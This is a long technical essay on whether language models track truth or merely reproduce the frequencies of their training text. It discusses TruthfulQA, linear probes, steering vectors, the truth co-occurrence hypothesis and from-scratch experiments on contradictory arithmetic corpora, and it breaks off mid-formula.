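# Do Language Models Track Truth or Only Agree with Their Training Text?

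## What it means to agree with a corpus and to track the truth

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers fit these models to an enormous body of text, called the training corpus, much of it from the web. The corpus contains errors, jokes, propaganda and old news alongside correct statements, so a fluent answer has at least two possible explanations. The answer may be common in the corpus, or something inside the model may track which claims are correct, regardless of what most people wrote. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how training works and of what researchers can read from inside a trained model.

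### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model receives the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for each possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over the whole corpus this pushes down a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

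$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of text in the corpus and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution. The loss is lowest when the two match, so *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to samples. The formula has no term for whether the text is true. If nine in ten documents on a subject repeat a myth, the best prediction for the next such document gives the myth a probability of 0.9.

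Post-training follows. In supervised finetuning, developers continue next-token training on pairs of prompts and good responses. In preference tuning, they use pairs of responses with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a fixed rule, such as checking a final number against the known solution. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the rule-based variant under its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

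*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes every stage of one such pipeline, including the data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came another 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in maths, code and question answering, and then training on long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, these stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Most of the training time therefore went into imitating text. But training time is a poor guide to influence, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that models pick up from the corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

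### Activations, probes and steering

The model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and another part transforms the result. These vectors are the model's activations. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer.

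A linear probe is about the simplest instrument that can read them. It computes one number from an activation vector $h$:

$$g(h) = h \cdot \theta + \beta$$

To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model a few thousand statements with known labels, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France", and stores the activations. The researcher then chooses $\theta$ and $\beta$ so that true statements score high and false ones low, and tests the probe on new statements. If it separates those too, $\theta$ is a candidate truth direction. Probing is attractive because it reads an intermediate step of the computation, whereas the model's reply to a direct question depends heavily on the phrasing.

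The labels, however, come from people. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label this false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau in training, in which case it has no judgment for the probe to detect. They also point out that a middling score is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be bad at separating statements of that sort. Even high accuracy shows only that the probe can read something correlated with the labels. If the true statements in the test data are also the more common ones, commonness is a confound, and a probe that detects it will appear to detect truth.

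Steering goes a step further than probing by adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. This works because each layer adds to the activations instead of replacing them, so the change carries forward to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. A common way to compute the vector, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) also describes, is to take the average activation over one group of examples and subtract the average over a contrasting group. If adding a supposed truth direction changes which statements the model affirms, the direction has some effect on output, which a probe alone cannot establish.

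### Two ways to get the right answer

Corpus agreement means giving a claim a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 1) based on how often it appears in the training text and how well it fits with the rest of that text. Fit matters because a model constantly processes sentences that never occurred in training but resemble many that did. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call a simple version of this the classic view of language models. On that view, a model trained on conflicting statements about vaccine safety tends to produce the most frequent one, whether or not it is true.

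Truth tracking means having credences that follow the facts even where the training text is mostly wrong or silent. Those are the cases that help distinguish truth tracking from agreement with the corpus. The web is overwhelmingly right about the capital of France, so a program that only counted sentences would answer correctly. The same is true of most quiz and exam questions, so a high score on them is almost no evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

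### Common falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the first well-known test of this kind. It tests models on popular misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It targets imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely under the training distribution. The paper contrasts these with failures to learn, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, got a multiplication wrong. More data and bigger models should fix bad arithmetic but make imitative falsehoods worse, since a model that imitates its training text better will reproduce the myths in it more faithfully.

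The 2021 results fitted that prediction. The best model, a GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% overstates the model's performance because "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. In most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

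Lin and colleagues tested early drafts of their questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without that filter. The filter may have favored odd phrasings that GPT-3 handled badly, but two checks suggest that the myths caused the failures. A separate model family that they hadn't used for filtering also got worse with size. And when they changed one to three words per question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form, larger models did better. Lin and colleagues concede that some subtler weakness in handling meaning is harder to rule out.

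The pattern did not last. A 2025 follow-up by the benchmark's creators, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, and that scores seem to improve with size even before post-training, which raises them considerably further. These gains are ambiguous evidence of truth tracking, because training text also includes debunkings, and a larger model may have absorbed more of them. The paper also notes that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions like it, as a target during post-training. A model can therefore stop repeating well-known myths without gaining a general ability to recognize new ones.

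### Rare truths

A corpus can be accurate but mention some facts too rarely for a model to learn them. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a learner can't work out from any pattern. Under their assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, they expect wrong answers on at least a fifth of birthday questions, even if the corpus contains no errors.

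Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could measure the effect of frequency directly because they worked with nanochat, a family of small models with a fully public corpus of about 97 million web documents. For each question, they searched the corpus for the answer and had another language model discard coincidental matches. Accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in 51 or more documents as when it appeared in one to five, except in the smallest models, which could answer almost nothing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that the gap persists in larger models.

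Not every such failure should count against truth tracking. No learner can recover a stranger's birthday from text that omits it, and the best available response is "I don't know". A question whose answer is missing from the corpus is a fair test only if the answer follows from things the corpus does contain. Mathematics is the clearest case. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* also cites frontier models that have contributed to work on open problems of Paul Erdős and produced counterexamples, since verified by outsiders, to long-standing conjectures. Nobody could have found those answers by counting documents. It is unclear how far that success extends to history or medicine, where claims rarely come with proofs.

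### Facts that have changed

Text also goes out of date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test on 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. Models without post-training gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data for 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. The training text covered the period of the newer facts, so the training cutoff cannot explain this. The older answers probably appeared more often in the text because people had had more years to write about them.

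Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, asked whether a model that gives an outdated answer lacks the newer fact or has stored it but ranks the old one higher. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder (heads of government, chief executives, football coaches and so on) and compared a plain question with one that began with a date. On a minority of the records, the model could produce the new name but still ranked the old one higher when the question was plain. Adding a date made the model give the new name in 61 to 81% of these cases, so a plain answer can understate what a model has stored. But a model that only agreed with its corpus date by date would behave the same way, because documents from 2024 mostly name the office-holder of 2024, so the result does not show that the model tracks the truth.

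When a fact changes after the training data ends, the corpus consistently supports an answer that is now wrong. Without newer evidence, a model can at most lower its confidence in the kinds of claims that go out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two errors that look alike from outside: stale recall, where the model names someone who held a post during training, and confabulation, where it names someone who never held it. Stale recall is the error we would expect from a model that agrees with its corpus.

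### Claims, counts and sources

In all these cases, a model can represent at least three separate things: the claim itself, how often people repeat it, and how reliable its source is. A source's reliability is how often its claims are correct, regardless of what any one claim says. A small calculation shows how much it matters to distinguish reliability from frequency.

Suppose a hundred documents discuss a question with two possible answers, A and B, which have even prior odds. Ninety documents give answer A, all copying a single source that is right 60% of the time. The other ten give answer B, all copying a second source that is right 95% of the time. Counting documents gives A a credence of 0.90.

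We can weigh the sources by their reliability, assuming they err independently. If A is true, the first source was right and the second was wrong, which has probability 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If B is true, the first was wrong and the second was right, which has probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38. The credence in B is therefore 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or about 0.93. The number of copies doesn't enter the calculation, so even nine thousand documents repeating A would not change the result.

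Knowing the two reliabilities is not enough. Someone who knew them but missed the copying would treat every document as independent evidence, and would compare 1.5 to the 90th power (for A) with 19 to the 10th power (for B). The odds would then favor A by more than a thousand to one. That would be the correct answer if the documents came from a hundred people who had each looked into the question. Frequency can be good evidence, but how good depends on who copied whom.

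The example also shows why a model's raw output may be a poor guide to whether the model tracks the truth. A model that has to predict the next document on this question does best by giving A a probability of 0.90. If it instead gave A the better-founded credence of about 0.07, its expected loss on that choice would rise from 0.33 to 2.36. Naming the source in the prompt doesn't help much, since a good predictor will then reproduce that source's answer, and it can do so for both sources without estimating which one is right.

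### What "measurably" requires

To show by measurement that a model tracks truth, a researcher needs a quantity to measure, the value it would have if the model only agreed with its corpus (the null), and a result that differs from that value. In the copied-source case, the quantity could be the model's credence in A when a plain question names no source. The null is 0.90, and full weighing of the sources gives 0.07. A result of 0.88 would be too close to the null to support the claim. A result of 0.5 would differ from the null but would be hard to interpret, because a model might also give 0.5 if post-training had taught it to hedge on disputed questions.

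Working out the null is often the hard part because it requires counting what the corpus contains, and the developers of most leading models do not publish their corpora. One way to avoid this problem is to write the corpus oneself. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) used contradictory solutions to maths problems, arranged so that pure frequency matching scores exactly 0.500.

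The null also depends on the instrument. For steering, the natural comparison is a push of equal size in a random direction. Hossain and colleagues found that adding their "newer fact" direction flipped the outdated answer in 29 to 62% of cases, depending on the model, while random directions flipped it in 18 to 31%. The difference is real, but a good part of the raw effect comes from disturbing the model at all. For a two-choice truthfulness test, the right null can be far above the 50% expected from guessing. In *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), a classifier reached 68.9% on the newer version of TruthfulQA using only surface features of the answers, such as negation and length, without seeing the questions.

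## Why predicting text can reward a sense of true and false

Suppose two worlds differ in some fact, but the people in both write exactly the same text. Models trained in the two worlds would receive the same tokens, have the same loss at every step, and end up with the same weights. Both would give a claim about that fact the same credence, although it is true in only one of the worlds. No loss computed on that text could favor the true account. This is the underdetermination argument, and it applies to any learner whose only evidence is text.

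*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example to language models. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Until somebody does the chemistry, people on both planets talk about "water" in the same way, so no corpus from that period could show which liquid they have. Once chemists publish their results, the two planets' corpora differ. The argument therefore fully applies only to facts that leave no trace in what people write, because nobody has looked or everyone who looked made the same mistake.

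Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give a formal model of the problem. An author with beliefs $w$ writes text $z$ with probability $p(z \mid w)$, and the corpus mixes the output of many authors:

$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w)}\left[p(z \mid w)\right]$$

Training fits the model to $p(z)$, and $w$ never appears in the data. Even $w$ may be false, because it stands for what an author believes. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) adds that text rarely records some kinds of fact, such as exact distances and forces, or events that happen at the same time.

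### What human authors add

Bender and Koller concluded from this kind of argument in 2020 that language modeling, since it uses only the form of text, "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning." The usual reply is that people in contact with the world wrote the text, so it contains some information about the world.

Mandelkern and Linzen defend a version of the reply that concerns reference, meaning what a word stands for. In their example, a student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. But when Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" does refer to Peano. It refers to him because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model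 may belong to that community too. This argument does little to show that a model tracks truth, because Luke's word refers to the right person even though his only belief about that person is wrong. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also points out that a word's shared history doesn't explain how a model's internal organization lets that reference guide its behavior.

Merrill and colleagues ask what can be learned from text if authors mostly write what they believe. In their simplest model, a speaker picks at random among the sentences she believes. Suppose she has just said that John has at least two cats. She must also believe that he has at least one, so she is exactly as likely to say that next as to repeat herself. If the second sentence did not follow from the first, some speakers who said the first would not believe the second, and the probability of hearing it next would be lower.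 Merrill and colleagues prove that comparing these two probabilities identifies entailment exactly, and they prove a similar result for speakers who try to be informative and brief. However, they estimate that simple counting would take about 10 billion sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many for ten-word ones.

A perfect model of the corpus would therefore contain information about which claims follow from which. But the proof assumes only that authors are sincere, not that they are accurate, and a consistent set of false beliefs also has entailments. A model could learn to distinguish truth from consistency only if the text contained some further pattern that separates accurate authors from inaccurate ones, and if representing that pattern lowered the loss.

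### Truthful and untruthful personas

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues described web text as the output of many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, each with its own beliefs and style. Accurate agents tend to share beliefs and ways of writing, and Joshi and colleagues call such a cluster of agents a persona. If the opening of a document reveals which persona its writer belongs to, a model that represents the persona can predict the rest better. Training could then produce something like a truth signal without any labels marking text as true or false.

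Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test whether the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, signal that an answer will be truthful before the model gives it. They trained a linear probe to predict this from the activations for the question. The probe reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65%. It did no better than chance on the instruction that came before every question, and it improved as Alpaca read more of the question itself. Since Alpaca had not yet answered, the probe must depend on something in the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest style or a false presupposition, and detecting either would require much less than judging whether a claim is true.

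They also finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% when the researchers graded the answers themselves. Finetuning on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. The training questions were factually unrelated to the test questions, and finetuning on ordinary trivia produced no gain, so the model seems to have learned a general tendency to answer truthfully rather than particular facts. On 83 questions from another set of misconceptions, however, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from habits that suit that test, where "no" is often the right answer.

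Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations by invented agents to test whether personas in the training data matter. Each equation began with its agent's name. Each operator symbol had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as true. In one corpus, two agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In a second corpus, each agent was accurate on a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. Probes trained on half the operators and tested on the other half performed better and more consistently with the first corpus.

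A further experiment left one operator out of the training data for some agents. When the training data had personas, the model used the true meaning of that operator for an agent who had been accurate on the other three. Without personas, it mostly used the false meaning for the most accurate agent, because the most similar agent in training was wrong about that operator. Before the model replied, separate probes could predict the true answer from its activations with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79 to 96% accuracy. Probes for an unrelated answer stayed below 50%. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then selects one according to the agent.

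Because the "true" meaning is chosen at random, swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the first corpus would produce another corpus of exactly the same kind. A model can learn from this corpus that there are two camps and which agents belong to each, but not which camp is right.

### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

In the arithmetic experiments, a name identified each agent. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a truth signal can form without names or differences in style. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than the average page to claim that the Earth is flat.

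Their training data consist of four-token sequences $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. A hidden bit $T$ equals 1 with probability $\rho$. If $T=1$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random draws from the set of all attributes, $\mathcal{A}$.

Now consider how well a model can predict the last token, assuming that it has memorized $g$. If it ignores $T$, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute the probability

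$$q = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

and each wrong one the probability $r = (1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$. Its expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{without}} = -q\log q - (|\mathcal{A}|-1)\,r\log r$$

A model with access to $T$ has no loss when $T=1$, since the answer is then certain, and a loss of $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ when $T=0$. On average that comes to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{with}} = (1-\rho)\log|\mathcal{A}|$$

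As the number of attributes grows, $q$ approaches $\rho$ and the wrong attributes together have a probability close to $1-\rho$. Each wrong attribute has a loss of $-\log r = \log|\mathcal{A}| - \log(1-\rho)$. The $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ terms cancel when we subtract one loss from the other, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{without}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{with}} \;\to\; -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho)$$

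$H_2$ is the binary entropy, the average information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. With logarithms to base 2, the saving is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. The limit is also a good approximation for moderate numbers of attributes. With 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.8$, the two losses are 2.517 and 1.800 bits, a saving of 0.717 bits.

The model does not receive $T$ directly, but it can infer $T$ almost certainly from the first pair. A random draw from 512 attributes is correct one time in 512, so at $\rho = 0.8$ a correct first pair raises the probability that $T=1$ from 0.8 to 0.9995, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. The model can therefore lower its loss by checking the first pair against memory, and this incentive is smallest when nearly all the text is accurate.

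### How a single layer computes the signal

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a very small model on such sequences and worked out how it does the check. It has one attention layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far, followed by normalization, which divides the resulting vector by its length. Every token has its own input coordinate, written $e$, and its own output coordinate, written $u$, so the learned matrix $W$ is easy to read. For a subject, the matrix adds the stored attribute and subtracts the subject:

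$$W e_x = \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \alpha_1 e_x$$

For an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute itself:

$$W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

All four coefficients are positive. Because attention averages over earlier tokens, the vector at $y$ or $x'$ contains a multiple of the sum:

$$\left(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\right) + \left(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\right)$$

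The first bracket compares the stored attribute with the observed one, and the second does the same for subjects. If the pair is correct, $u_{g(x)}$ and $u_y$ are the same coordinate, as are $e_{g^{-1}(y)}$ and $e_x$, so the terms largely cancel. If the pair is wrong, the sum keeps four separate terms, and its squared length is greater by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

Before normalization, a linear probe cannot use this difference. Each vector at $y$ is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. The vectors for two correct pairs, France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, therefore add up to the same total as the vectors for the two wrong pairs made by swapping the capitals. Any linear score also has the same total for both, so no threshold can separate the two correct pairs from the two wrong ones.

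Normalization removes the obstacle by dividing each vector by its length. Part of the vector, such as the coordinate that marks the token's position, is the same for correct and wrong pairs, so after the division it is larger in whichever vector was shorter. Suppose all four coefficients equal 1 and the other positional terms cancel. The vector at $y$ then has length $\sqrt{2}$ after a correct pair and $\sqrt{3}$ after a wrong one. After normalization, the position coordinate is 0.71 in the first case and 0.58 in the second, so a threshold between these values separates true from false.

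The same step changes the prediction at $x'$. After a correct pair, the smaller length increases the score of the stored answer $g(x')$ relative to the others, so the model predicts it with more confidence. After a wrong pair, the leftover term for $g(x)$ has the same score as $g(x')$, so the probabilities are flatter, as they should be when the next attribute is random.

### Two phases of training

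In a version with all parameters trainable, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, the model learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorized the correct attributes and predicted them with a probability near 1, even after a wrong first pair. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model became less confident after wrong pairs. Higher values of $\rho$ delayed the second phase, as the smaller reduction in loss would suggest, but it still occurred at $\rho = 0.999$. When every training sequence was true, the linear separation never appeared in the trainable model. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases.

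Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model trained on web text, and the results were less clear. Memorization rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 88% at the end of training. Over the same period, a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true improved from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Both measures rose together for much of training, and the researchers found no sign that normalization created the separation between true and false text. The separation built up gradually over many layers, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that early-layer probes mostly pick up whether a sentence is negated. The one-layer mechanism thus shows that such a signal can form, but Pythia seems to compute its own differently.

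More pretraining also doesn't steadily improve how models use the distinction between true and false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 by giving them examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then asking about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance repeatedly rose and fell during training, while results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. In a related arithmetic test, the larger model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% over about 40 billion tokens of training. These swings show that the model did not simply acquire a sense of truth once and rely on it from then on, though its activations could still contain a stable truth signal, since the tests measure only its answers.

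### Evidence from ordinary text and a larger model

The hypothesis depends on false statements clustering in natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in a dataset of labeled events, where 2.09% of the mentions labeled as certain were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same document were both certain-false with probability 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *MAVEN* that they built the collection from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles.

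A bigger problem is that the "certain-false" label applies to events rather than statements. For *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge from the text alone whether each event happened. In one of their examples, a train driver "was unable to stop in time", and the event "stop" is labelled certain-false even though the sentence may be true. So the doubling shows that events which did not happen cluster in the same articles, but it is hardly evidence about false statements. The effect is also small. If one mention has the label, the chance that another from the same document has it rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%, whereas in the toy data the first pair almost completely determines whether another is false.

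Tests on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B support the hypothesis more directly. Ravfogel and colleagues had the model complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. We would expect this if the model uses earlier errors to predict that more will follow. But it would also happen if the model treated the false sentences as examples of the task, so the result doesn't establish that clustering in the pretraining text is the cause.

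In most middle and late layers of this model, a linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy. They then tried steering the model by adding, at layer 11, three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, and so partly undid the effect of those sentences. The direction therefore affects the output, at least for this one kind of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that directions that separate true from false across many domains may not affect the output in this way.

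### What "true" means in the toy world

Ravfogel and colleagues state that "truth" in their toy data means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. Because errors are spread evenly across the wrong attributes, the correct one can be the most common even if most sequences are false. At $\rho = 0.2$ with 512 attributes, the correct attribute appears in about 20% of cases, while each wrong one appears in under 0.2%. But real errors are often coherent falsehoods, which follow one consistent rule and give the model a competing answer to memorize. If nine in ten sequences gave the same wrong capital for each country, the model would store the wrong capitals. The accurate sequences would then produce the mismatch, and the circuit would treat them as false. A linear signal of this kind measures agreement with the corpus, even if it separates the test sentences cleanly.

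A model can still do more than count documents on a single question. In the earlier example, ninety documents copied answer A from a weak source and ten copied answer B from a good one. If the documents with answer B also match the majority on a hundred well-established facts, and those with answer A often don't, a model that represents which texts are generally accurate could group B with them, although B is in the minority. The next-token loss rewards this grouping because it helps predict which answer each document will give. But when the question appears without a source, the best prediction is still A. Getting the model to answer B would take a further training signal, and the finetuning experiment on Alpaca suggests that even a small set of truthful answers can have a similar effect.

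## Models trained from scratch on contradictory answers

Suppose a corpus answers every question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, in the same style. A model that only matched this corpus would give each answer half the probability. Krestnikov trained models on such corpora to see whether they depart from that even split. The models had between 3.5 million and 3.08 billion parameters. They started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge of the subject, and the frequency of every answer was known exactly. Whether one answer was correct was also unrelated to whether the next one was, so a model could not use earlier errors to predict later ones.

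The main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the random-error corpus, the second copy of each problem contains an arbitrary mistake, so this one might end in 2x + 11. In the coherent-error corpus, a single false rule for each type of problem produces all the wrong solutions. For example, the rule for expanding brackets turns a(b + c) into ab + c, so the wrong answer to this problem is always 2x + 5.

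### How a pairwise comparison can mislead

Researchers usually score such models by pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives the correct solution a lower average loss per token than a wrong solution paired with it. This measure favors the correct answer whenever errors can take several forms.

In the random-error corpus, the generator could have made 12 different errors on the average problem. A model that copies frequencies but hasn't memorized which error goes with which problem gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the wrong answers, so each gets about 0.042. The correct answer is then twelve times as likely as any single wrong answer, and the model gets every pair right, even though it gives the wrong answers together the same probability as the correct one. With N possible errors, each wrong answer gets 0.5/N, so the model gets every pair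 right whenever N is at least 2. Adding new kinds of error to the corpus will therefore raise pair accuracy even if the model's split of probability between correct and wrong answers stays the same.

Krestnikov's alternative, the aggregate share, compares the correct answer with all the wrong ones together:

$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_N$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have written for that problem. In the example, the wrong solutions' probabilities add up to 12 × 0.042 ≈ 0.5, so the share is 0.5. If the model had instead memorized the one error in the corpus, that error would have probability 0.5 and the others 0, and the share would be the same. The frequency-matching null is therefore exactly 0.500, however many errors are possible.

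The two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Parameters | Aggregate share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Aggregate share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12M | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26M | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86M | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When errors are random, the 86M-parameter model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer. That is 9 points above the null of 50%, while pair accuracy is 37 points above 50%. At the three smaller sizes, the correct answer's aggregate share of the probability shows no preference for it, although pair accuracy suggests a strong one.

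A small model that has only partly learned arithmetic spreads some probability over many wrong strings, and the aggregate share counts them all, so the low shares in the small models don't mean that those models prefer errors. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without any errors, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86M but only 64.1% at 3.5M. A small preference for the truth in the smaller models could therefore go undetected.

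With coherent errors, the model shows no preference at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions are a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When both solutions are the same length, the share at 86M is 49.3%.

A comparison of two answers can mislead in another way. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that models trained on false capitals preferred the false capital in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons. In a game that used the same facts, the models' choices moved toward the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 points.

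### Where the nine points come from

The training loss is lowest at a share of exactly 0.5, where the model matches the corpus, so the loss doesn't reward the preference seen at 86M. The extra nine points must come from the model's imperfect fit. A natural explanation is that one set of rules produces all the correct answers, while the model has to memorize random errors one at a time.

Some of the excess could also come from the measure, which excludes any string outside the list of possible errors. If a model puts part of its probability for wrong answers on strings that the generator never writes, the share rises even though the correct answer is no more probable. Krestnikov concedes that the test on error-free text does not rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions. However, a second corpus with a different generator, in which each problem appears solved either correctly or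 incorrectly, gave almost the same share (59.4%) at 86M parameters. With that corpus, the preference appeared from 12M parameters upward.

The preference for correct answers also persists when they are in the minority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86M model gave correct answers a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from a model that matched training frequencies. Wrong answers together were still more probable, but they were divided among several forms, so the correct answer could be the most probable single answer.

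A model often gives its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on claims about fictional entities from up to 100 simulated experts, who each made independent errors. When every expert was right about only 20% of the facts, the model trained on all 100 was right more than 80% of the time if it always gave its most probable answer. If it instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

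So a model can be much more accurate than its sources while only copying their frequencies. If it chooses the most probable answer, it can be right even when most sources are wrong, because their errors are split among different answers. This splitting, which also inflates pair accuracy, helps someone who wants a correct answer, but it disappears when many sources share a misconception. Krestnikov's models show a similar difference between random and coherent errors when they write out their own solutions. At 86M parameters, the model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and the model trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%.

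### Does the length of the false rule matter?

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A good predictor of text can also be used to compress it, so perhaps training favors whichever set of answers has the shorter description. Correct arithmetic has a short description, and so does one consistent false rule, but a list of random errors does not. If so, the model should give the correct answer more probability when the competing false rule has a longer description.

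The first test gave each type of problem several false rules and chose among them at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the 3.5M model's pair accuracy from 47% to 79%. That increase, which at first looked like strong support, came entirely from dividing the wrong answers between two forms. The aggregate share, measured later on the same models, was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

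A second test, the description-length ladder, used one false rule with a table of L stored numbers:

$$a \cdot b + T[\,|a| \bmod L\,]$$

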